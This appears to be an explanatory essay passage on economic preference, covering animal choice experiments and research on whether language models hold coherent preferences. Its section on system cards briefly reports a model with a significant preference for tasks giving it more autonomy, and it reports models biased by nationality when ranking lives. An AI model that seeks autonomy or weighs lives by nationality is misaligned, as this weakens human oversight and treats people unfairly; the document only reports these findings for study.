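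By itself, this is a fairly easy test. If a pigeon picked a number of pecks at random between 0 and 8,000, it would pass five times in eight, and four such pigeons would all pass about 15% of the time. But Kagel and Battalio report that the result also held at other rates of food per peck and with other amounts of free food. It failed only at the highest rate, where either the amount the birds worked was very unstable or their experience of high rates had changed their preferences. It was hard to find out which because each observation in that range took at least three months.

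The pigeons may have worked less only because each peck now earned less food. Kagel and Battalio don't claim that the birds calculated anything. They quote Samuelson's comparison with a particle in physics, whose path may minimise some quantity although the particle has no purposes. They also knew of no attempt to find a prediction that would distinguish animals that calculate from animals that merely behave as if they did. In *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, Rachlin, Green and colleagues go further and call demand theory less a psychological theory than a definition of psychological utility.

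### What a good shell is worth

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and Appel investigated whether the crabs feel pain by giving them small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell was of a preferred species. Most of the shocked crabs stayed, and when the researchers then offered them a new shell, they approached it faster than unshocked crabs did, inspected it more briefly, and were more likely to move in.

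In a related experiment, researchers raised the shock gradually. The crabs first visibly reacted at the same intensity whatever the shell, but it took a stronger shock to make them leave a preferred shell. So that first reaction may be a reflex, while leaving depends on what the crab would give up. The extra shock a crab tolerates to keep a better shell resembles the exchange rate between two goods in economics. If crabs left poor shells at 12 volts on average and good ones at 16, we could say the better shell was worth an extra 4 volts to them.

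The crabs' behaviour fits an economic preference, but the experiment tests few of the axioms. Each crab had only one kind of shell, so comparing the two groups can't show whether any individual crab ranks its options transitively. The trade-off could also come from a simple mechanism in which contact with a good shell raises the threshold at which a shock drives the crab out. In a later experiment, crabs were less likely to leave when they could smell a predator, as we would expect if they were weighing one danger against another. But a strong smell from a harmless source also made them less likely to leave.

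### Why a third option should not matter

If an agent ranks A above B and B above C, she will pick A from a menu of A and B, and also from a menu of all three. Adding C changes neither A nor B, so it gives her no reason to rank them differently.

Animals rarely pick the same option every time, so researchers need versions of this principle that apply to proportions. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give two:

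- Regularity: adding an option never increases the proportion of choices that go to an existing option.
- The constant-ratio rule: adding an inferior option leaves the ratio of choices between the existing options unchanged.

Suppose a bird picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. When we add C, the bird picks it 20% of the time. The constant-ratio rule then requires A to fall to 48% and B to 32%. If A instead falls to 55% and B to 25%, the bird breaks the constant-ratio rule but not regularity. If A rises to 65% and B falls to 15%, the bird breaks both.

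Breaking regularity is much stronger evidence against an economic preference than breaking the constant-ratio rule. Suppose the bird has a complete and transitive ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes with its mood. Whenever it ranks A first among all three options, it also ranks A above B, so it can't choose A from the three more often than it chooses A over B alone. The bird must therefore satisfy regularity. It can still break the constant-ratio rule, because the moods in which it picks C may mostly be moods in which it would otherwise have picked B.

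### Birds, bees and slime mould

In *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Waite (2001) reports that gray jays made choices that fit no single ranking of the options. A jay's choices suggested that it valued an option less when that option was paired with one alternative than with another. Waite also describes earlier experiments in which some honeybees chose intransitively between artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and one other feature. When animals compare options two at a time and each option is better in one respect, they may weigh the features differently from one pair to the next.

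Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, tested whether adding a third option changes how the two species choose between two others. The jays' options differed in the amount of food and how far into a tube the birds had to go to get it. In both species, adding the third option changed the relative preference between the original two, and some results violated regularity. Shafir and colleagues reject the view that evolution should have made animals' decisions immune to such effects.

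Results from other birds vary. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), seven birds violated regularity when they were offered a third, inferior kind of flower, six of them by choosing the best kind more often. Bateson (2002) offered starlings a constant number of food pellets, a moderately variable number or a highly variable one. Overall, the starlings violated neither transitivity nor regularity, but they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three options were present. This violates only the constant-ratio rule, so a fluctuating ranking could explain it.

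One of the largest effects comes from *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould. It is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and it feeds by spreading out a network of tubes. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered it foods that differed in how much oatmeal they contained and whether they were in the light, which damages the cell. They found that its preferences were transitive, but that they changed with the menu. Yong, in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, gives the proportions:

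| Food | Two foods on offer | Three foods on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 3% oatmeal in the dark | About half | About 80% |
| 5% oatmeal in the light | About half | About 20% |
| 1% oatmeal in the dark | Not offered | Very few |

The weakest food attracted almost no moulds, yet the share choosing the 3% food rose by about 30 percentage points. Differences between the moulds' rankings can't explain this, because if only half of them rank the 3% food above the 5% food, no more than half can rank it first of the three.

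Beekman and Latty (2015) conclude in *Brainless but Multi-Headed* that organisms value options by comparing them and that this doesn't require neurons. Compared with the 1% food, the 3% food is better in one respect and equal in the other, whereas the 5% food is better in one respect and worse in the other. A mould that compares foods in pairs could therefore favour the 3% food when all three are present.

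*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina et al., 2011) proposes a mechanism without such comparisons. When more fluid flows through one of the mould's tubes, the tube thickens and carries still more, so an early lead tends to grow. In the paper's mathematical model, commitment to a food likewise attracts further commitment. If this feedback is strong enough, the mould can settle on any of several foods, depending on where it starts. How strong it must be depends on the number of foods, so adding one can change the outcome even though the quality of each food is fixed.

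This shows that choices can shift without a shift in values. But the model does not easily explain the direction of the shift. If the 3% and 5% foods have exactly equal quality, swapping them changes nothing in the model, so a third food should not favour either. To explain the result, we would have to assume that the two foods differed slightly in quality despite the even split between them, and that the feedback magnified this difference when there were three foods.

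Nicolis and colleagues contrast the mould with colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nest sites through weaker feedback. In some experiments, adding an option didn't change these colonies' preferences, although Beekman and Latty report that it can change those of individual ants. Guala's hiring committee, by contrast, was inconsistent even though each of its members was consistent. So we can't infer whether a group has economic preferences from whether its members do, or the reverse.

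### Hungry birds

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think many of the animals' violations come from a flaw in how researchers test them. We can describe a menu to a person, but an animal has to learn about its options by trying them, and it may eat different amounts while training on different menus. Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to coffee afterwards is not being inconsistent if she later prefers coffee to lamb, because she has eaten in the meantime.

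To test this explanation, they trained starlings with two main options, 5 units of food after 10 seconds or 2 units after 4 seconds. Both gave half a unit per second of waiting. They also gave the birds one of two inferior options, or decoys, which provided either 5 units after 20 seconds or 1 unit after 4 seconds. The birds had to wait another minute between meals whatever they chose, so they ate much more with the large decoy than with the small one.

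The experiment had three parts.

1. Without any decoy, the researchers gave the birds extra food to imitate the effect of each decoy on how much they ate. When the birds had eaten less, they preferred the larger main option more strongly.
2. Six starlings trained with the decoys and no correction for food. Their preferences tended to shift in the same direction, and they broke regularity in one of the two comparisons where the researchers expected it.
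3. Another six trained with the decoys but got extra food to make up the difference. Their preferences did not change detectably, and they broke neither rule.

If a decoy affects how a bird compares its options, the bird's preferences should depend on whether the decoy is present when it chooses. But neither group's preferences changed significantly when the researchers removed the decoy for some trials within the same treatment. Hunger therefore explains these results better than comparison. Still, six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of comparison, and the evidence for a shift in the uncorrected group was only borderline.

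Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the idea to an experiment in which two groups of gray jays first made 25 practice choices and then chose between one raisin 30 cm inside a tube and three raisins 70 cm inside, which probably seemed more dangerous. The group with poorer practice options was more willing to go deep. These jays had collected about 25 raisins per bird by then, compared with about 62 in the other group, so they may have needed the food more. For instance, if a hoard's value is the square root of the number of raisins in it, getting three raisins instead of one is worth an extra 0.19 to a jay with 25 raisins but only 0.13 to a jay with 62.

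Schuck-Paim and colleagues make the same suggestion about hummingbirds that chose between flowers yielding about 92, 82 and 60 joules per second. A bird that spent a fifth of its visits on the poorest flowers would take in less energy, which might strengthen its preference for the best ones. But if it split its other visits evenly, its intake would fall by only about 6%, which seems a small change to explain a shift in preference. They present this as a possibility to check and don't claim that hunger explains every violation.

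The slime mould is a harder case for them. According to Yong, it typically touches all the foods before moving towards one, so moulds offered different menus have no long training period in which to eat different amounts. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the shift in starved moulds, which presumably started out equally hungry.

### What the reply costs

A third option can also change what an animal can expect to happen next. Suppose a bird can visit a nearby bush with 5 berries, or a distant tree that has 12 berries with probability 0.4 and is otherwise empty. The tree offers 4.8 berries on average, so the bird goes to the bush. If we add a small bush with 2 berries next to the tree, the bird can eat those whenever the tree is empty. The trip to the tree now yields 4.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 berries on average, so the bird should go there instead. The small bush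 has changed its choice between the two original options, even though it would never choose the small bush over the nearby one. Its choices are still consistent if we describe its options as whole trips.

An animal's learning history matters in a similar way. Schuck-Paim and colleagues note that animals often learn faster about rewards they get when in greater need. Two birds offered the same options may therefore have different expectations about them, as Nora and Ben did about their boxes.

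If we include hunger and expectations in the description of an option, we need more evidence to predict a choice. We can no longer infer what a starling will prefer when it is full from what it prefers when it is hungry, unless we know how its preferences depend on hunger. Biologists can't always predict how hunger will affect a preference. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that hungrier starlings favoured the larger, later reward, but they cite other studies in which hungrier animals favoured the smaller, sooner one.

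Gray jays illustrate the difficulty. In the raisin experiment, the jays with smaller hoards took more risk, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggested that they had more to gain. Nevai (2007) discusses jays that took more risk after researchers had increased their hoards, and explains this with a model based on the animal's state. Both explanations can be right if the value of extra food falls as the hoard grows over one range of hoard sizes and rises over another. For example, a few more raisins may be worth little to a jay that will starve anyway, and a great deal to one that has almost enough for the winter. But a theory that allows any such curve can fit either result after the fact.

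The reply also weakens the evidence for economic preferences. A pigeon could eat more or less in a session when the same work earned half as much food, so its hunger could differ too. If one of the four had worked more and violated the weak axiom, we could have said that its state had changed, so it was choosing between different options. We can't use a change of state to explain away the jays' choices while treating the pigeons' success as a test of the axiom.

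Schuck-Paim and colleagues used the best remedy with their starlings. They measured the effect of food separately, predicted which comparisons would break regularity, and checked that the violations disappeared when they equalised how much the birds ate. Where researchers can do this, the reply yields a prediction that could be false, unlike a general appeal to some unmeasured difference in hunger or expectation.

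### When it pays to represent values

The experiments so far concern patterns of choice. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, asks why an animal would evolve preferences in a more demanding sense, as internal states that represent the value of its available actions. These states need not be conscious, and the animal need not have goals in mind.

Spurrett argues that economic preferences help an animal choose efficiently. A thirsty animal at a waterhole has to weigh water against predators, lost feeding time and the energy needed to go elsewhere. No single physical quantity, such as calories, measures all of these, so a common scale for comparing actions would help.

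The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose view Spurrett discusses, doubts that most animals need this. Other organisms often gain by deceiving an animal, as a cuckoo does when it lays an egg that resembles the host's. But the parts of one animal's body share its interests, so signals such as hunger and thirst should be reliable, and a fixed order of priority among the animal's drives could be enough. Sea slugs, for instance, eat almost anything, but a hormone suppresses their feeding while they lay eggs, so they avoid eating their own eggs without representing them as a bad meal.

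Spurrett replies that the body is harder to monitor than this suggests. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors that normally detect sugar, and an animal has to combine signals from many unevenly distributed receptors just to tell whether it is too cold. Parasites may also interfere with its signals. Even with perfect signals, an animal with fixed priorities would miss worthwhile exchanges. One that always put water before food would pass up a large meal for one more sip. Priorities among drives also don't settle choices within a single activity, such as which of two eggs a gull should sit on.

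Spurrett accepts that representing values has drawbacks and that many behaviours can do without it. On this account, evolution should favour preferences when an animal can use the same muscles for several purposes, when its needs or surroundings are hard to interpret, and when the benefits of better choices outweigh the drawbacks. Sterelny's drives may even satisfy the definition of preferences if they represent how strongly the animal needs something, so part of the disagreement is about words. The substantive disagreement is about whether drives merely override one another or the animal can trade them off. Evidence from hermit crabs supports trading off in at least one case, since the quality of the shell affected how large a shock they would tolerate.

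Monkeys also provide direct evidence of such states. When a monkey chose between two targets by looking at one, neurons that controlled its eye movements were more active for the target with the larger expected reward, before its eyes moved. Spurrett also treats learning from rewards as a sign of preferences, because the animal must compare the reward it gets with the one it expected. By this standard, bees, crabs and octopuses probably have preferences. The slime mould is a less clear case. *Decision-making without a brain* (Reid, MacDonald and colleagues, 2016) reports that it compared the quality of two options over repeated samples. Parts of the mould also pulse faster near food and slower near light, so the rate of pulsing could be a crude common scale. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether the pulsing represents value or merely moves the mould.

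On this account, an animal can have real preferences that break the axioms. Nerve cells save capacity by signalling how a thing compares with its surroundings instead of its absolute size, and Spurrett suggests that they do the same for value. Suppose three options have values of 10, 8 and 6, and the brain divides each value by the total on offer. With only the first two options, the signals are 0.56 and 0.44. Adding the third changes them to 0.42 and 0.33, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.11 to 0.08, and the animal should confuse the two options more often. This explains why a third option might matter, but in Bateson's starlings and the slime mould, the preference between the original options became stronger, so at least one other mechanism must be involved.

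### Three kinds of rationality

The philosopher Don Ross argues that economists didn't model the economic agent on the human being, and that the concept may fit simpler creatures better. An insect's goals stay much the same throughout its life, whereas a person's tastes change with age and company, and she may come to regret what she wanted.

The intransitive honeybees and the slime mould count against the strongest version of this claim, because a simple nervous system, or none, doesn't guarantee consistency. But they don't show that people fit the model better. The holiday questionnaire gave each person 84 chances to be intransitive, far more than an animal choosing among three options has, so we can't compare the rates directly. Ross's suggestion is also about stability over a lifetime, and most of these experiments were much shorter.

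The biologist Alex Kacelnik, one of the researchers who tested the starlings, separates three things that people mean by rationality:

- Economic rationality is consistent choice, which we can describe as maximising some utility function.
- Biological rationality is behaviour that maximises fitness, or roughly, the animal's success in passing on its genes.
- Psychological rationality is reaching beliefs or decisions by reasoning.

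The pigeons that received half as much food for their work passed a test of economic rationality, but the test didn't show that they reasoned or that they worked the best amount for their survival. The slime mould failed such a test, but its way of choosing may still serve it well in its natural habitat. Strong feedback lets it commit to a food quickly, and it may rarely encounter the combinations of food that researchers use to reveal its inconsistency.

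An animal that always did what was best for its fitness would also be economically rational over fully described outcomes, because fitness would rank those outcomes. The bird with the tree and the two bushes is a simple example. But an animal can also choose consistently in ways that harm its fitness. A moth that always flies towards the brighter of two lamps has a complete and transitive ranking of lamps by brightness, but it may burn to death by following that ranking.

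## Do language models have preferences in the economic sense?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. In some ways it is a better subject than a starling for testing the axioms. A starling gets hungry and remembers what it ate, but a model can start every conversation in the same state, so researchers can offer it the same choice many times and change only the wording. They can also ask it about outcomes that nobody could arrange for a bird, such as a fall in global poverty. But the model's choice usually has no consequences, so most tests measure only its stated preferences.

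### Turning answers into utilities

Many researchers use a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. It has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's.
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and require it to name the one it prefers with a single letter.
3. Ask the same question several times (usually ten), then swap the two outcomes and ask again.
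4. Count how often the model picks each outcome across both orders.
5. Find the utilities that best fit these frequencies.

The last step uses a random-utility model. It assumes that whenever the agent compares two outcomes, the utility of each is an average value plus some random noise, and that the agent picks whichever is higher at that moment. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of picking x over y is

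P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot 9 times out of 10 when the kayak is option A, and 7 times out of 10 when it is option B. Averaged over the two orders, it picks the kayak 80% of the time. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets every variance to 1, and we can do the same. Since Φ(0.84) is about 0.8, the kayak's utility is 0.84 × √2, or about 1.19, above the parrot's. If the model also picks the parrot over a horse 70% of the time, the parrot's utility is about 0.74 above the horse's. The kayak's utility must be about 1.93 above the horse's, so the model should pick the kayak over the horse about 91% of the time.

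Researchers check predictions like this on pairs they left out when fitting the utilities. If the model usually picked the horse over the kayak, no utilities could fit all three frequencies. Researchers rarely ask the model about every pair, because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. *Pre-training interventions* collected 12,500 comparisons for 500 outcomes.

The zero and unit of utility in a random-utility model are arbitrary, as they are in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But differences in random-utility values measure how reliably the language model picks one outcome over another, whereas differences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities measure which gambles an agent would accept. If someone always takes $101 over $100, a random-utility model would assign the two amounts very different utilities, even though she wouldn't risk much for the extra dollar.

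### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, about 500 outcomes. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

- Completeness: more capable models were more decisive, picking the same outcome more consistently when the question changed.
- Transitivity: more capable models had fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed one.
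- Expected utility: in more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery was closer to its expected utility.

Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems as they get larger, and that these systems are more than opinions repeated from their training data.

The transitivity result is impressive, since a model that answered at random would form a cycle in 25% of triples. The median person in the holiday questionnaire violated transitivity in about 7%, although that count included violations involving indifference. But many of the model's comparisons were easy. The outcomes included receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, which a model can rank consistently without subtle values.

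The result on expected utility is harder to explain away, because the fitted utilities come from how reliably the model chooses between outcomes, and the method doesn't force them to predict how the model values gambles. The trend held even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, its utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of its utilities for individual candidates winning. However, the error shrinks without disappearing, so the models only approximate expected utility.

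Completeness allows indifference, so it isn't the same as decisiveness. And a model that must answer A or B has no way to leave a pair unranked. An example in *Utility Engineering* shows why this matters. When researchers offered OpenAI's GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it chose whichever option was labeled A. Regardless of order, it chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

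Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o answers A when it is indifferent. In support, they found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into ties, made the utilities fit better across many models. But a tie in the data could also reflect a gap in the ranking, which the small-improvement test might reveal. For example, GPT-4o might reliably take $3,500 over $3,000 but still answer A in both orders when choosing between $3,500 and the car. The random-utility model can't represent such a gap because it places every outcome on one scale.

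### A way to say "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether wording affected the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software documents before the questions. The rankings remained highly correlated.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first significantly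 changed their ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay much the same overall while many close comparisons change. Khan and colleagues asked about opinions and cover letters, where a model may lean only slightly either way.

Khan and colleagues also tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates between lives, so their test did not exactly replicate the original study.

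If "No preference" meant that GPT-4o was indifferent, its forced choices should have averaged out to ties across both orders, but they didn't. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it doesn't state when a neutral answer is available, as a person might if she thought it wrong to rank lives by nationality. Or the forced choice may produce a pattern that corresponds to no preference, which is closer to what Khan and colleagues think. The checks in *Utility Engineering* can't distinguish between these explanations, because every version of its question required one of two answers.

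### Can a single ranking explain the answers?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven language models whose weights are public. The models compared pairs of options, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

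If a single ranking with random noise produced the answers, the frequencies should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. In the earlier example, a model that picks the kayak over the parrot 80% of the time, and the parrot over the horse 70% of the time, must pick the kayak over the horse at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found violations larger than sampling error could explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

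They conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. This conclusion is too strong, because the condition follows only if the noise is equally large for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.1, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Their formula implies that the model picks x over y 92% of the time and y over z 51% of the time, but x over z only 64% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though the model has a single ranking.

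Other results don't depend on how noise varies. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a weaker standard, which requires only that some ranking of the options matches the model's choice in each pair at least half the time. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, failed even this standard. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

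Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model combines several consistent rankings, and that each answer comes from one of them. The rankings play the role of the voters in the voting paradox. They point out that models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about four rankings, while Google's Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one.

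But several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. The fit also gave one small model, OLMo 3 7B, almost five rankings of cities by population, even though that question has one correct ranking. The model may have had several ways of guessing. The method was also less reliable in simulations with five rankings than with four or fewer. All seven models are fairly small, so the most capable models may do better.

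*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on an easier task, choosing between investments that differed only in expected return and risk. For instance, one investment had an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another had an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models answered with a single letter.

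To produce an answer, a model gives a score u to every word or symbol it might write next, and picks option i with probability

exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum covers all the possible words and symbols, and τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the answers are. If B scores 1.39 more than A, the model picks B four times as often at a temperature of 1, and sixteen times as often at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly equivalent to adding random noise of a certain shape to each score and picking the highest total. So every model fits some random-utility model for a single menu, simply because of how it generates text. A real test is whether an option keeps the same utility when the menu changes.

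Buchanan and Foster found that the models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, and that all twelve models were risk-averse. But changing an option's position could change how much a model valued it. Adding a clearly worse third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, as it did with Bateson's starlings. The models' rankings were fairly stable, so these shifts affected choices mainly when a model was close to indifferent. The models therefore satisfied the axioms needed for a ranking much better than those needed for stable differences in utility.

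### Acting on a preference

A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked but ignore that ranking when it acts. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared stated preferences with behaviour in three of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Then they let it move between four virtual rooms containing letters, which it answered as it read them. The letters in one room were about its favourite topics, and the other rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

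In some sessions the models could move freely. In others, they began with 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room after reading four letters.

| Room | Price of entry | Payment for entry in the reward sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism | 2 coins | 20 coins |

With 200 coins, a model could enter the room with its favourite topics 10 times or the room with criticism 100 times. The design resembles the experiments in which rats pressed levers to get drinks. Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between the models' statements and their behaviour, though the two matched more closely for some models and conditions than for others. The models were less consistent on a questionnaire about well-being, where irrelevant changes to the instructions generally altered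 their answers.

These correlations suggest that the models' stated interests are meaningful, but they don't show whether the models' preferences satisfy the axioms. The models' responses to payment are also hard to interpret. If a model stays with its favourite topics when criticism pays ten times as much, it may value the topics highly or may not value coins at all.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used tasks instead of coins, and made the models do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In separate experiments, the models chose between two questions to answer, between pieces of professional work (such as tasks from real estate or manufacturing), and between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, such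 as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Part of this trend came from models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position. Without them, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional work, the 13 remaining models showed no clear trend.

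Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues would treat many of the same answers as ties. If a model always picks the first option when it is indifferent, its choices can form a cycle without violating any axiom, since an indifferent agent may pick either option. But if it picks the first option even when it would otherwise have a clear preference, the position is affecting its choice. Researchers can tell which is happening by improving one of the options and seeing whether the model switches, as GPT-4o did when the money rose to $10,000. Until someone does this for the models Wang and colleagues tested, the claim that coherence increases with capability is better supported for questions than for professional work.

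Developers also measure their models' preferences and report them in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a welfare assessment. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that used pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. It reports that a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether models preferred it. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. *Section 5* of the same summary adds that Mythos Preview's stated preferences were harder to shift by nudging than those of earlier models. These results describe which tasks a model ranks highly, but they don't establish that its ranking is transitive or complete.

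Zhou and Ackerman (2026) give the clearest evidence of a gap between what models choose and how they act, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including which countries' citizens to save and which policies to adopt. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, accident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

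| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, against no urging | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A model that preferred one outcome and believed better work would make it more likely should have worked harder for that outcome, unless it wasn't worth the extra effort. The second comparison shows that the models could produce better work. They may not have believed that the sponsor would pay, but they did respond to the text about the sponsor, since they wrote worse for harmful causes in the third comparison. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking in a choice test is not evidence that the ranking motivates the model elsewhere. Stronger incentives might still have an effect, because in three of the four areas both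 outcomes were lives saved and differed only in whose lives they were.

### What could explain a good fit?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that tests of whether a model's choices fit a single utility function diagnose a trained system, but don't establish that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to assess welfare. A good fit has at least three possible explanations. If a model reliably picks kayaks over parrots, something in the model may favour kayaks whatever role it is playing. Or its developers may have trained it to present an assistant character who likes kayaks. Or people may write more favourably about kayaks than about parrots, and the model may reproduce that pattern.

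Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling the model to play a different character, or by testing it before its developers train it to be an assistant.

| Source of the ranking | With a different character | Before assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| A stable state of the model | Stays the same | Could be present or absent |
| The trained character | Changes | Absent or much weaker |
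| The training text | Changes if people write differently about such characters | Already present |

Telling a model to answer as a different person can greatly change its utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce quite different rankings, so even if a utility function fits the assistant's choices well, that doesn't show that the ranking belongs to the model as a whole.

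The effects of training text are harder to separate from those of assistant training. Larger models from different companies have similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text, but companies also train their assistants in similar ways. Anthropic's models favour helpful and harmless tasks, which are roughly what developers reward, so a trained character is a natural explanation for that preference. Wang and colleagues argue that the aversion to tedious work is different, because companies want models to do such work and often reward them for it. However, they had no access to the models as they were before assistant training, so they couldn't check where the aversion came from. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. This shows that further training can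 create a preference, but not that it created the ones models already have.

Tests with unfamiliar options would help too. If utilities fitted to ordinary outcomes also predict a model's choice between a parrot and a 37% chance of a kayak, the model can't just be repeating comparisons that people have written down, though it may still have learned from text how people generally reason about gambles.

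Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, as they chose between tasks. They found a pattern in this activity that tracked what the model preferred as its instructions changed. Strengthening or weakening the pattern in Gemma changed its choices, so the pattern helped cause them. The researchers developed their measure of the pattern with the helpful assistant, but it could also be used to predict and steer the choices of other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's.

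This combines the first two explanations. The model seems to have a fairly stable way of representing what its current character prefers, but how it ranks the options depends on the character. If the same pattern already guided choices before assistant training, the model would have learned from text how to represent a character's preferences, and its developers would only have chosen which character it usually plays.

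## When does a broadened concept of preference stop saying anything?

Shoppers, pigeons, slime mould, default rules and language models all have preferences in one sense or another. A sceptic may suspect that a concept this broad excludes nothing, and that calling something a preference tells us only that it happened. This criticism is fair for some uses of the word but not others. People can easily miss the difference because they call a theory precise for two separate reasons.

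### Rigour and strength

A theory is rigorous if it has exact definitions and its claims follow from them by proof. It is strong if it rules out a lot of what might happen. The theory that represents an agent by a set of utility functions is as rigorous as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but weaker, because it also allows gaps in her ranking. A representation theorem doesn't make a theory stronger, because the axioms and the utilities describe exactly the same preferences. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) call such theorems "no more than equivalence results" in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, though they also suggest several uses for them.

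Even a rigorous assumption may rule out nothing. Economists often assume that a shopper's utility function is concave, which means roughly that extra amounts of goods are worth less and less to her. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that, by Afriat's theorem, if any utility function in which more is better fits her purchases, a concave one does too, so no list of purchases could show that the assumption is false.

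We can measure the strength of the axioms of preference by counting patterns of answers. Suppose we ask an agent about each pair drawn from three options, and she answers that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or prefers neither. There are three pairs with three possible answers each, so she can give 27 patterns of answers. With four options there are six pairs and 729 patterns.

| What we require of her strict preferences | Three options | Four options |
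|---|---|---|
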